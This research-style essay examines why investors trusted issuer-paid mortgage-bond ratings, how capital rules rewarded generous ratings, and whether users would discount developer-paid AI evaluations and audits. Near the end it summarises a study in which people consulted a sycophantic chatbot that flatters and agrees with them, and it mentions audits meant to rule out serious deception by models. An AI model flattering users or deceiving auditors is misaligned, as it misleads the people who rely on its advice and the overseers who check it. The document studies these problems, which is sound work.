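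Griffin and Tang checked CDOs without relying on hindsight, by comparing the AAA ratings on tranches with the ratings that an agency's own model and default standards would have produced. Under those standards, the tranches would have been rated BBB on average and worth 20.1% less. A margin of 44 basis points adds up to only about 2.5% over 5.6 years. This suggests that the price was wrong on the day of sale, though it doesn't prove that buyers were careless, since they may not have had the agency's calculations.

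### Spreads while the loans got worse

If buyers were watching loan quality, spreads should have risen between 2005 and 2007. Ashcraft and colleagues measured how much protection AAA holders lost in those years. For each half-year, they built a default model from data available three months before the period began, then used it to predict defaults on every loan in the new deals. From those predictions, they worked out how large a cushion similar loans would have needed under earlier standards.

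The predicted default rate climbed steeply in 2006 and 2007, but the cushion below AAA, the share of a deal that absorbs losses before the AAA bonds do, hardly changed. Adjusted for risk, that cushion shrank by 13 percentage points for subprime deals and 3 points for Alt-A deals from early 2005 to mid-2007. Slowing house prices explain about half of the decline, and riskier loans explain much of the rest.

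A rough example suggests how much this should have raised yields. Suppose a AAA bond has a 20% cushion, and buyers see a 5% chance of a housing slump. In 2004, a slump would have cost the pool 15%, and AAA holders would have lost nothing. By 2006, the loans were worse, and the same slump would have cost the pool 28%. AAA holders would have lost the 8% beyond the cushion, which is 10% of their 80% share of the pool. With a 5% chance of a slump, their expected loss would have been 0.5%, or 9 basis points a year. That would be a big increase for a bond paying 7 to 24 basis points over LIBOR.

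Spreads seem to have fallen rather than risen, both in Deku and colleagues' European data and on AAA tranches of American CDOs. The general fall in corporate spreads may explain why mortgage investors accepted lower spreads, but it wouldn't explain why they didn't demand more relative to other bonds as mortgage bonds got riskier. The evidence is patchy because neither set of figures tracks AAA American mortgage bonds through to 2007.

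This happened just as buyers were apparently becoming more selective among bonds, which is odd but possible, because buyers can rank bonds correctly even when the whole market is priced too low or too high.

Some of the difference in losses between early and late bonds was bad luck. AAA bonds from 2003 to 2005 lost 0.3%, and those from 2006 to 2008 lost 4.8%. Homeowners who borrowed earlier had usually gained from years of rising house prices before prices fell, so they were less likely to owe more than their homes were worth. But Ospina and Uhlig find that later bonds did worse even after allowing for house prices, and they cautiously agree that rating standards slipped.

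### Risks that buyers may have missed

Rating agencies may have overlooked the financial health of the sponsor, which a deal's separate legal entity is supposed to make irrelevant. Faltin-Traeger, Johnson and Mayer (2011) checked this in *Sponsor Risk and the Performance of Asset-backed Securities*, using more than 110,000 American asset-backed securities issued between 1995 and 2008, most of them backed by home loans. Securities kept their ratings for longer when their sponsors had high credit ratings, had more capital, worked in several markets or serviced the loans themselves. Many of these patterns held for bonds issued well before the crisis, so the agencies could have learned from them.

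Buyers didn't ignore sponsors completely. Faltin-Traeger et al. cite a 2006 report in which Moody's linked weaker sponsors to higher spreads and worse performance. But He et al. found that buyers added just 8% to AAA spreads for a full-letter drop in the issuer's rating, which is only 2 basis points on a margin of 24. It is hard to say whether that was too little, because Faltin-Traeger et al. measured the time until a downgrade, not the money lost.

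False information about the loans was harder for buyers to spot. *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (Piskorski, Seru and Witkin, 2015) found that sellers' disclosures misstated the borrower's housing equity in 7% to 14% of loans. These loans defaulted 70% more often than similar loans. The problem affected securities from every reputable seller, so buyers couldn't avoid it by buying only from well-known sellers.

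Misreporting had a fairly small direct effect on a pool. If 10% of the loans are misreported, and the default rate is 20% for honest loans and 34% for the others, the pool's default rate is 21.4% instead of 20%. With 7% to 14% misreported, a pool has about 5% to 10% more defaults than its disclosures imply. If the pool lost 10% of its value, misreporting would account for up to about 0.9 percentage points of that loss. A AAA holder might never notice this, but the BBB tranches of the New Century deal made up only 3.45% of the pool, and an extra 0.9 points of loss would destroy about a quarter of them. The estimate covers only lies about housing equity. Borrowers and lenders could also have lied about income, especially on loans with little documentation.

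The Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013), a reply to an early draft of the study, argued that any deception had little or no effect on what investors decided to buy. This is consistent with Piskorski and colleagues' evidence that the misreported loans did real damage. Investors may have assumed all along that some of the data was false, in which case the yield already included some allowance for it. Or they may not have cared much about false data while house prices were rising, in which case they would have paid the same price even if they had known the truth.

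## Why buyers held bonds whose ratings they may have doubted

A bank could think a AAA rating too generous and still want the bond, because regulators based the bank's required capital on the rating, not the bank's own opinion. Fund managers had a similar reason to buy if their clients required a minimum rating and their success depended on beating other managers' returns.

There is good evidence that such incentives affected what people bought, but most of it comes from bonds backed by commercial property or from the period after the mass downgrades began. Many people who worked with mortgage bonds seem to have been sincerely optimistic about house prices, which would have given them less reason to doubt the ratings.

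### What a AAA rating saved in capital

Regulators require banks and insurers to fund part of their assets with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that shareholders take losses before depositors or policyholders do. Before 2002, an American bank needed 8 cents of capital for every dollar of investment-grade commercial mortgage bonds, whatever the grade. In January 2002, regulators cut this to 1.6 cents for AAA and AA bonds. The table, based on figures from Stanton and Wallace, shows the capital needed to hold $100 million of each asset.

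| Asset | Bank, before 2002 | Bank, from 2002 | Life insurer, from 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA or AA commercial mortgage bonds | $8.0 million | $1.6 million | $0.3 million |
| A bonds | $8.0 million | $4.0 million | $0.3 million |
| BBB bonds | $8.0 million | $8.0 million | $1.0 million |
| The mortgages themselves | $8.0 million | $8.0 million | $2.6 million |

If a bank's shareholders expect to earn 10 percentage points a year more than the bank pays its depositors and lenders, each $1 million of capital costs the bank an extra $100,000 a year. From 2002, a bank needed $6.4 million less capital to hold $100 million of AAA bonds than to hold the same amount of BBB bonds or mortgages. This would save the bank $640,000 a year, or 64 basis points on the investment.

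On the rough figures used earlier, a bank that saw a 10% chance that the AAA bond should have been rated BBB would want about 11 extra basis points of yield. The capital saving is worth almost six times as much. The bank could therefore accept a lower yield than before the rule change and still be better off, without trusting the agency any more than it used to.

The saving is worth less to a bank that has plenty of spare capital. It also disappears if an agency cuts the bond to BBB, because the bank then has to find the other $6.4 million, probably at a time when new capital is expensive.

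Life insurers' capital requirements were the same for AAA and A bonds, which gave them no reason to prefer AAA. But insurers had a strong reason to hold mortgage bonds instead of mortgages, because mortgages required almost nine times as much capital as bonds rated A or higher. Stanton and Wallace estimate that holding AAA commercial mortgage bonds instead of mortgages reduced the capital required in 2007 by $4.3 billion for insurers and $3.0 billion for banks.

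### What happened when the rule changed

The 2002 change is a natural experiment because it made AAA and AA bonds more useful to banks without making them any safer. The fall in yields relative to corporate bonds that Stanton and Wallace found did not extend to BBB bonds, as it probably would have if buyers had simply come to trust the agencies more.

The cushion protecting AAA commercial mortgage bonds from losses shrank from 15.3% of the deal in 2004 to 12.4% in 2006, and anyone could see it shrinking. Neither naive buyers nor better loans easily explains why investors accepted this. Insurers, mutual funds and other large institutions held about 90% of commercial mortgage bonds by 2007, and the average loan stayed between 65% and 70% of the property's value from 1995 to 2008. Stanton and Wallace calculate that if the 2005 deals had kept the cushions of 2000, the senior bonds in most of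 them would have lost nothing.

Ratings changed along with prices. Stanton and Wallace compared commercial and residential mortgage bonds that started out below AA. They say the capital rules did not change for the residential bonds. From 1998 to 2000, the odds that a rating change was an upgrade to AA or better were a fifth as high for commercial bonds as for residential ones. In 2002 they were about six times as high, and by 2003 the difference had nearly disappeared. This pattern fits a burst of upgrades around the time when a higher rating became more valuable to banks.

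But the chart of yields starts in July 2002, six months after the new rule took effect and about two years after regulators had approved it, so it can't show how yields were moving before the rule. Insurers held half of these bonds, and their charges for AAA bonds didn't change. Commercial banks held only 8.5%. Banks could still have moved prices if they were the keenest buyers, but that is a large effect to attribute to such a small share. The cushions had also been shrinking since about 1997, so the rule can't have started that trend.

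### Banks that chose the riskier bonds

A bank that wants to economize on capital can buy AAA bonds and, among those with the same capital requirement, choose the ones with the highest yield. Under the international rules that Germany adopted in 2007, a typical AAA tranche required about 1 cent of capital per euro. If the tranche pays 30 basis points more than the bank's own borrowing costs, the bank earns about 31% a year on that capital. At 60 basis points, it earns about 62%. A bank that is short of capital may prefer the higher-yielding tranche even if it knows that tranche is riskier.

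Efing (2016), in *Arbitraging the Basel securitization framework*, used the German central bank's records of which bank bought which bond to test whether banks favored higher-yielding bonds among those with the same capital requirement. The main sample covers 58 banks and 1,884 floating-rate tranches issued between 2007 and 2012, more than half of them backed by mortgages. Among tranches with the same requirement, an extra percentage point of spread made a purchase 34% more likely than average. For banks close to the legal minimum of 8% capital, it almost doubled the likelihood. Banks with more than 17% capital showed no preference for higher yields.

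The pattern also appears within the AAA grade. Banks with capital ratios of 10% or less bought AAA tranches that paid an average of 22 basis points more than those other banks bought.

Efing then identified tranches whose ratings looked too good given their high yields. Banks short of capital were more likely to buy these. Buyers could see from the yields that the market doubted the ratings, so Efing concludes that at least some of them knew the bonds were overrated. A high yield can also compensate for illiquidity, but loan performance also suggests that these banks bought riskier bonds. Nine months after purchase, borrowers were behind on a larger share of the loans in the tranches that capital-short banks had bought, and thicker cushions against losses didn't make up for the difference.

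Banks with low regulatory capital ratios tended to favor high yields, but a low ratio of capital to total assets did not predict this. The regulatory ratio counts safe-looking assets at a fraction of their value, and the two ratios are only weakly correlated. The result doesn't fit another possible explanation, that weak banks take risks because their lenders will bear much of the loss if things go wrong. If that were the reason, the simple ratio should predict risky buying at least as well as the regulatory one. In the published version of the study, *Reaching for Yield in the ABS Market* (2020), Efing also finds no evidence that differences in banks' sophistication explain the result.

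The size of the benefit is less certain. Efing estimates that purchases by capital-short banks promised about four times the return on required capital that other banks' purchases did, but this figure depends on statistical adjustments. A plain comparison gives returns of 74% for capital-short banks and 47% for other banks, a ratio of 1.6.

These banks also bought later than the investors whose judgement is in dispute. All the tranches date from 2007 or later, when doubts about ratings were increasingly public. American loans backed only 4% of the structured debt on German banks' balance sheets at the end of 2008. The study is strong evidence that banks will buy bonds with doubtful ratings when the rules reward them for it, but it can't establish that buyers of American mortgage bonds already doubted their ratings in 2005.

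### Fund managers and clients who saw only the rating

Pension funds, which aren't subject to banks' capital rules, usually hire outside managers and give each one a mandate, a set of rules about what to buy. If the mandate treats all bonds with the same rating alike, the manager can raise the fund's return by choosing those with higher yields.

This can pay off for the manager even when it is a bad deal for the client. Suppose AAA mortgage bonds pay 20 basis points a year more than the manager's benchmark, but each year there is a 5% chance of a slump that destroys 10% of their value. The expected loss is 50 basis points a year, so the client is 30 basis points a year worse off on average. Yet the manager has an 86% chance (0.95³) of going three years without a slump and beating the benchmark in each of them. If a slump does come, rival managers who bought the same bonds will look just as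 bad.

Ashcraft and Schuermann examined the public accounts of one such client, the Ohio Police & Fire Pension Fund, which had $11.2 billion invested at the end of 2006. The fund was under pressure to earn more because it had only 78% of the money it needed for promised benefits and could not meet a state requirement to close the gap within 30 years. Outside managers ran all of its investments.

Managers of its investment-grade bonds could buy nothing rated below BBB−, and each portfolio had to average A or better. Over three years, they were expected to beat a broad bond index and rank in the top half of their peers. Private mortgage bonds made up less than 1% of that index. At the fund, they appear to have grown from 12% of the bond portfolio to 34% in a single year, while government-backed mortgage bonds fell from $490 million to $59 million. (Ashcraft and Schuermann inferred the private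 holdings from a broader category in the accounts, so the exact shares are uncertain.)

Investors whose mandates set limits by credit rating could earn more from subprime bonds than from corporate debt with the same rating. In June 2006, an index of A-rated subprime bonds paid 54 basis points, while credit default swaps on A-rated American companies paid 24.

The managers beat the index by 26 basis points in 2006, or about $2.1 million on an $800 million portfolio. After $1.3 million in fees, the fund kept roughly $800,000 in return for moving heavily out of government-backed bonds and into bonds that could default.

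The client would have had trouble noticing the extra risk, because a breakdown of holdings by rating put private mortgage bonds in the same column as safer corporate bonds. In 2007, Ohio's attorney general accused the rating agencies of helping to defraud the state's pension funds. This suggests that the state believed it had relied on the agencies, though anyone considering legal action has a reason to say so.

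Ashcraft and Schuermann suggest judging a manager's structured bonds against an index of structured bonds. The manager would then get no credit just for moving into structured bonds, and would have to find the better ones.

The Ohio case shows how a mandate could reward a manager for ignoring doubts about ratings, but it doesn't show that these managers had doubts. A manager who fully believed the ratings would have made the same trades, because the bonds would have seemed to offer extra yield without extra risk.

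### The case that buyers believed the ratings

Mortgage professionals who expected a crash had good reason to protect their own money. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) checked whether they did. They sampled mid-level managers, both buyers and issuers, from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006, and traced their home purchases and sales through public records. For comparison, they did the same for stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and lawyers who didn't specialize in property.

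People who saw the crash coming might have sold a home before 2007. Even if they couldn't judge the timing, they could have avoided buying a second home or moving to a more expensive one between 2004 and 2006. The securitization managers did neither and instead increased their exposure to housing during the boom, especially in Southern California, where prices were rising fastest. Their homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of the analysts and lawyers.

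Large bonuses might have led even managers who were pessimistic about housing to buy second homes. The stock analysts are a useful comparison because they worked for similar firms and probably received similar bonuses. Cheng and colleagues also looked for signs that the managers had bought cautiously relative to their incomes and found few, though their income data were noisy.

The study is better evidence of the managers' views on house prices than of their views on ratings. These managers weren't subprime borrowers, and they may have hedged in ways that property records don't show, such as betting against homebuilders' shares. A trader could also have thought the agencies far too lenient but seen no urgent reason to demand a higher yield, because he expected rising house prices to keep the bonds safe.

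*Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2012) models investors who want complete safety and who, like the banks, overlook an unlikely outcome. It shows how this shared oversight could produce a boom and a crash without anyone knowingly selling or buying a bad bond.

For example, suppose a pool of loans will pay $120 in good times, $90 in a downturn and $60 in a recession. A bank that considers all three outcomes can sell $60 of completely safe bonds. If everybody forgets about the recession, the bank can sell $90 of bonds that look safe, and it does. Then mildly bad news reminds people that a recession is possible, and that each bond would pay only 67 cents on the dollar in one. Investors who wanted complete safety all try to sell at once. The price falls sharply even though the news was minor, because there are too many bonds.

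Gennaioli and colleagues think that the speed of the fall in house prices and its effect on AAA securities, especially CDOs, surprised both buyers and sellers. They don't claim that investors thought prices could never fall. They point to a similar episode in the early 1990s, when interest rates dropped and homeowners repaid their loans so fast that even mortgage securities designed to withstand early repayment lost value. But their paper is a theory with historical illustrations. It explains how honest error could have caused the boom, but doesn't establish how much of the boom was due to error.

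### How to tell the explanations apart

Prices alone can't show why buyers held these bonds. A buyer who accepts a spread of 30 basis points on a risky AA subprime bond may think a crash very unlikely, or may expect one but need the rating. Better evidence comes from who bought the bonds and whether their behavior changed when the rules did.

If rules drove demand, the buyers under the most pressure should have bought the riskiest bonds the rules allowed. The evidence from German banks fits this prediction well. Demand should also have shifted when the rules did, and the evidence from the commercial mortgage market fits that, with the gaps already described. Optimism about property doesn't easily explain either result, because it should have affected banks with plenty of capital as well as those with little, and BBB bonds as well as AAA ones.

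If shared optimism drove demand, people should have invested their own money accordingly, and differences in outlook should have affected purchases even among buyers who faced similar rules. The home purchases fit the first prediction. Efing cites research by Chernenko, Hanson and Sunderam on mutual funds and insurers that fits the second. It found that experienced fund managers and those who had lived through severe losses bought fewer non-prime mortgage bonds, which capital rules can't easily explain.

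The two kinds of evidence also come from different years, with the home purchases dating from 2004 to 2006 and the German data starting in 2007. Optimism may have kept doubts small during the boom, and capital rules may have kept some banks buying after doubts grew. The explanations could also work together during the boom, since a manager who put the chance of a crash at 3% instead of 10% would have found it much easier to go along with a mandate that rewarded extra yield.

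A stronger test would use records of who bought American mortgage bonds from 2004 to 2006. Researchers could compare buyers with similar expectations of house prices but different capital positions. If the buyers short of capital bought more of the high-yielding bonds within each rating grade, as German banks later did, optimism about house prices could not be the whole explanation.

### Private ratings at American insurers today

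Ratings still determine how much capital American life insurers must hold against their bonds. A newer kind, the private letter rating, has made it possible to observe buyers' doubts about ratings alongside their demand for the bonds. The agency discloses a private letter rating only to the party that pays for it, but regulators treat it the same as a public rating.

In *Market Knows Best*, Drexler and Polacek (2026) report that life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew tenfold to $478 billion in 2025, about 8% of their general account assets. Insurers say they use these ratings to keep sensitive information confidential, but critics think the ratings are lenient.

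A rule change at the end of 2021 helps separate the two explanations. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates state regulators, replaced six capital classes with twenty. Before the change, insurers had to hold capital equal to 4.46% of the value of any BB bond. The new requirement was 3.15% for a BB+ bond and 6.02% for a BB− bond. An insurer with $100 million of bonds that deserved a BB− could now reduce its required capital by about $2.9 million if it got a BB+ from a private agency.

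Confidentiality was probably not the only reason large insurers used private ratings. Drexler and Polacek measured each insurer's gain or loss from the change using the bonds it held in 2017, when the NAIC published its proposal. Large insurers facing bigger increases in required capital moved further into privately rated bonds from 2018 onward, which confidentiality alone would not explain. Small insurers showed no clear effect.

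Buyers evidently priced privately rated bonds by their real risk. These bonds paid 126 basis points more than publicly rated bonds with the same grade and similar features, and they defaulted more often. Among bonds rated BBB+ or better, their default rate was 1.3 percentage points higher, a difference equivalent to about three notches. When Drexler and Polacek compared bonds with similar spreads, the extra default risk almost disappeared. Insurers still used the inflated grade to calculate their capital.

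Some of the 126 basis points compensates investors for illiquidity rather than doubt about the ratings, since privately rated bonds are harder to sell. Drexler and Polacek estimate that illiquidity could account for nearly 50 basis points. The extra spread also varied widely around the 126-point average. It was only 59 basis points for privately placed corporate bonds, which made up about half of the privately rated sample. The evidence on defaults is weaker than the evidence on yields because only 64 privately rated bonds defaulted.

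In this market, the investor pays for the rating, but that doesn't prevent inflated ratings when the investor wants a high one to show a regulator. Reformers have often proposed investor payment to reduce inflation, and earlier studies found that agencies paid by investors were stricter than those paid by issuers.

A Columbia Business School study supports the same conclusion. When a bond moved from the regulators' assessment to a private rating, its grade rose more than four times as often as it fell, according to Institutional Investor. The study estimated that insurers needed $4.5 billion more capital. KBRA, a rating agency with an interest in the outcome, replied in *Private Credit* (2026) that this is only about 0.6% of the roughly $753 billion they hold. The Columbia researchers answer the point about scale by noting that private ratings are concentrated among the largest insurers with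 the most exposure to high-yield bonds.

Rating-based rules evidently still create demand for generous ratings, although the effect of the 2021 change seems to have faded. In Drexler and Polacek's data, it peaked that year and was gone by 2025, which they attribute to tighter oversight. Insurers have had to give regulators the reasoning behind each private rating since 2022, with penalties since 2024. In January 2026, regulators were also due to gain the power to challenge ratings they think unreasonable, but KBRA reports a delay. If this power has already discouraged lenient ratings, it can only be because people expected it to take effect.

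When S&P rates an insurer and is uneasy about another agency's rating of a bond the insurer holds, it substitutes its own assessment, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* (2025). People who buy annuities from the insurer can't protect themselves this way, because they don't see the ratings or choose the bonds.

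## Whether users of developer-paid AI evaluations would discount them

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or whether its safeguards work. Developers run many of these tests themselves and bring in outside organizations for others, so users must decide whether to discount results the developer paid for, much as bond buyers had to decide whether to discount ratings the issuer paid for. The conditions that led bond buyers to discount ratings hold fairly well for everyday failures, such as wrong answers to customers, because users can test for these failures and soon notice them, but the conditions hold poorly for rare disasters.

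*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of the most capable AI models are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from the models' developers. They work under confidential contracts, and developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Even an evaluator that takes no fee needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model, which gives it a reason to soften criticism. Some of the paper's many contributors work for evaluators and stand to gain from more auditing, but they had no obvious motive to exaggerate how much evaluators depend on developers.

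### What users could do instead of demanding yield

A bond buyer who doubts a rating can ask for another 10 basis points of yield. Users of AI evaluations have other ways to act on their doubts, most of which are harder for researchers to measure.

| User | Possible response to doubt | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Business customer | Retest the model, ask for a guarantee, pay less or buy elsewhere | Testing costs money, and rivals' evaluations may be no better |
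| Insurer | Charge a higher premium, test the model or exclude AI claims | Few past claims to learn from |
| Investor | Pay less for the developer's shares or ask for more disclosure | Share prices reflect many other things |
| Regulator | Run its own tests, demand documents or impose fines | Limited staff, access and legal powers |
| Member of the public | Ignore the model's advice or stop using it | Little information, and no control over other people's use |

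Retesting is worthwhile only if the result might change a decision. Suppose a developer reports that its model answers 95% of customers' questions correctly, but a business thinks there is a 20% chance that the true figure is 85%. The model it uses now costs the same and gets 90% right. The business expects 93% from the new model on average, so without a test it would switch. A test would help only if the developer's figure were wrong, in which case the business would keep its old model and avoid losing 5 percentage points. The test is therefore worth 20% of 5 points, or 1 point on average.

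If a business answers 100,000 questions a year and each error costs it $10, one percentage point of accuracy is worth $10,000 a year. The business wouldn't pay $30,000 for a test, but a company with a million questions a year would. The smaller business buys the new model despite its doubts, and people studying sales figures couldn't detect those doubts.

A customer could ask for a guarantee instead of relying on the evaluation. Mosaic Insurance and Munich Re's aiSure offer up to €15 million (about $16 million) of cover for losses when a model misses an agreed accuracy target, according to The Royal Gazette. The insurer sets the target for each model based on what the provider has promised its customer. If a developer advertised 95% accuracy but would guarantee only 85%, the gap could be a sign that the advertised score was inflated, although a cautious developer might also leave some margin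 for bad luck.

### Where the conditions for discounting hold

Bond buyers discounted ratings most clearly below AAA, where they would soon lose money if the loans went bad. A business would likewise soon lose money if its AI agent mishandled refunds. It may also face lawsuits, because courts have yet to settle how much care a company must take when it uses AI. Business customers and their insurers therefore have money at stake, at least in failures that hurt the business itself.

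Users of AI evaluations can see only part of the evaluator's conflict of interest. Anyone could count how many deals a bond issuer brought to market, and during the boom buyers charged large issuers more. AI users may know that a developer commissioned a test, but not how much it paid or whether it could block publication. Evaluators are also small, so they could depend heavily on access to one large developer's models. Brundage and colleagues put the staff of two of the main nonprofit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, at roughly 21 to 50 and 15 to 20.

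AI models are also harder to compare than bonds. Thousands of tranches had the same grade, so a buyer could ask why one paid more than another. The few leading AI developers publish results from different tests run under different conditions, and they keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose four standard levels of assurance, from limited checks that rely largely on the company's own information to an audit thorough enough to rule out serious deception. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible. A shared scale would help users compare audits, but they could easily mistake a measure of how thorough the audit was for a grade of how safe the model is.

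AI customers have better information than bond buyers had in one respect. A business can try a model on thousands of its own cases, whereas bond buyers couldn't test how a pool of mortgages would perform in a recession before buying it. Such trials reveal common errors, but if a failure happens once in 10,000 uses, the business needs about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Customers also can't test models that a developer uses only internally, or safeguards that it keeps secret for security reasons.

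Users would soon discover a model's common errors, but years without a disaster would be weak evidence that the risk of one is low. Suppose a user thinks a model is equally likely to have a 1% or a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90% at the higher risk and 99% at the lower. After ten such years, the user should still see a 48% chance that the annual risk is 1%. Investors in mortgage bonds had a milder version of this problem, because rising house prices hid the difference between good and bad loans for years.

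### What insurers have done

Insurers charge a price for bearing losses, so their terms are the nearest equivalent to a bond yield. Many have responded to AI by trying to limit what they cover. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three standard clauses for general liability policies that exclude some or all injury and damage claims arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. AIG, Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to restrict their liability for AI claims, according to S&P Global.

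In July 2026 it was too early to know how many insurers would adopt the standard clauses. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption of some form of exclusion but thought some insurers would charge an extra premium instead. By October the head of Marsh, an insurance broker, was warning that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

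These blanket exclusions apply equally to carefully evaluated and untested models, so they aren't discounts in the sense used for bonds and can't show what insurers think of the evaluations. An insurer could believe every published score and still refuse to cover AI because it can't predict how courts will assign blame.

Other insurers do use evaluations to set their terms, but they tend to rely on tests designed for insurance. According to Fortune (2025), the startup AIUC combines a technical standard and independent audits with insurance priced according to how safe the system is. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to get a policy backed by AIUC's certificate, after tests that included more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. Armilla, another specialist, evaluates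 models itself before covering them, according to its profile on the website of Lloyd's, the London insurance market.

Insurers commission more tests, which they would have less reason to do if they were happy to rely on developers' evaluations. This is only modest evidence of discounting, because an insurer needs to know how a particular company's agent will behave with its customers, and a developer's general tests might not show that even if they were honest. Accounts of how the insurance policies work also come largely from the companies selling them. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* treats the certificate as a claim that has yet to earn credibility.

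It also matters who pays when the insurer's own tests are wrong. Armilla is a managing general agent, a firm that writes policies on behalf of insurers, and those insurers usually pay most of the claims. Like a lender that sells its mortgages, such an agent could have too little reason to test carefully, unless it shares in the losses or the insurers watch it closely.

Premiums could eventually provide a good test of discounting. Suppose a policy pays out $1 million and a clean audit implies a 1% chance of a claim each year. An insurer that sees a 10% chance that the audit is wrong, and that the true figure is 5%, expects to pay

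(0.9 × $10,000) + (0.1 × $50,000) = $14,000.

The doubt adds $4,000 to an expected cost of $10,000. Researchers could check whether systems with higher premiums later produced more claims than others with the same certificate, as they did with yields on equally rated bonds. They could also check whether insurers charged more when the developer had chosen the auditor.

That would take years of suitable claims. A Gallagher study cited by Insurance Journal found that AI lawsuits rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, but a third of them concerned patents, copyright or injuries such as the misuse of personal data. Those cases provide little evidence of whether a safety evaluation was accurate.

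### Evidence on scores and trust

To test directly whether customers discount developers' scores, researchers could look for models that did worse in independent tests than in the developer's own. They could then check whether customers paid less for those models, did their own tests or went elsewhere. The insurance terms don't show whether ordinary customers discount the scores.

Gaps between scores are also hard to interpret. If a developer reports 80% on a test and an independent laboratory reports 70%, both could be right if the developer gave the model more computing time for each question. This is like comparing two bond spreads measured over different reference rates. To adjust for such differences, researchers need to know exactly how each test was run, and Brundage and colleagues say that public reports often leave out critical details.

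*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment on how people respond to warnings. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter and agree. Each person saw either no label, a notice that they were talking to an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the effects of sycophancy.

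The plain notice made no detectable difference. The two stronger warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and their moral trust in it by 0.16 to 0.18. These effects are small. If trust is normally distributed, a drop of 0.18 means that a random person who saw the warning would trust the chatbot less than a random person who saw no label about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. The warnings had even less effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced people.

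People can evidently become a little more doubtful and still act much as before, so the experiment gives some reason to expect that a line disclosing the developer's payment would do little to protect the public. But the warnings were about the chatbot's behavior, not who had paid to evaluate it. The experiment is also poor evidence about professional buyers, because a company choosing a supplier has little in common with someone seeking advice about a relationship.

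Interviews in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) suggest that trust in an AI label depends partly on who issues it. Many interviewees liked the idea of a central body, while one wanted users to certify systems. Another thought most people probably wouldn't care about understanding the system properly. Interviews can show what people think would reassure them, but not whether they would pay less for a model if its developer had hired the label's issuer.

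### What new audit rules let users do

Capital rules made AAA ratings valuable even to banks that doubted them. The two main American commitments on AI audits don't yet give users a similar reason to value audits they doubt, and they differ greatly in how much users will learn.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They made the promise in an accord they signed with President Trump in September. Under the accord, each company should have internal safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor that assesses whether they work, and a board committee that receives the auditors' reports, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. None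 of these four layers involves publishing the findings. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A customer could therefore know in January that a company has an auditor without knowing anything the auditor has found.

Illinois will require much more disclosure. From January 1, 2028, developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit report must cover the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

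| | White House accord | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Timing | Hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 | Yearly audits from January 1, 2028 |
| What the auditor checks | Whether the company's safety controls work | Whether the company complies with the law's safety-framework rules |
| Who receives the findings | A committee of the company's board | The public and state officials, in redacted form |
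| User's remedy for a bad audit | None in the accord | No right to sue under the law; the attorney general enforces it |

A customer could use the Illinois reports to compare developers, ask about the redactions or write the audit into a contract. In *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, Shumaker expects the law to change both vendor contracts and the checks companies make before buying. A customer who wants compensation for relying on a bad audit would probably need a contract that provides it. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York's law also expressly bars private lawsuits, while California's does not but leaves civil penalties to the state's attorney general.

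Another law firm, Akerman, described the Illinois audit as checking whether developers follow their own stated protocols, a narrower purpose than its name suggests. A developer that misses one demanding target might get a worse report than a developer that meets easy targets. Readers would have to compare the protocols as well as the audit results, much as bond buyers had to look at the loans behind two tranches with the same rating.

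Illinois forbids developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other and doesn't let payment depend on the result, which removes the most direct conflict of interest. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year. The same hope of repeat business made issuer-paid ratings suspect.

Other rules could create reliance on evaluations regardless of whether users trust them. Developers that sign and comply with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are presumed to comply with its AI Act, and the code requires outside evaluations where developers can find qualified evaluators. Developers therefore have a reason to want evaluations that satisfy the regulator.

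A proposal by Fathom, an American nonprofit, could extend the incentive to users. Fathom wants government-authorized organizations to verify AI systems, and verification would create a presumption that a company had taken proper care, according to a session summary in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*. An opponent in court could try to rebut the presumption. If the presumption also covered customers, and cut a business's chance of losing a $5 million lawsuit from 2% to 1%, verification would be worth $50,000 to that business even if it thought the verifier careless. The business might also avoid retesting the model, because finding a fault would make the presumption easier to rebut.

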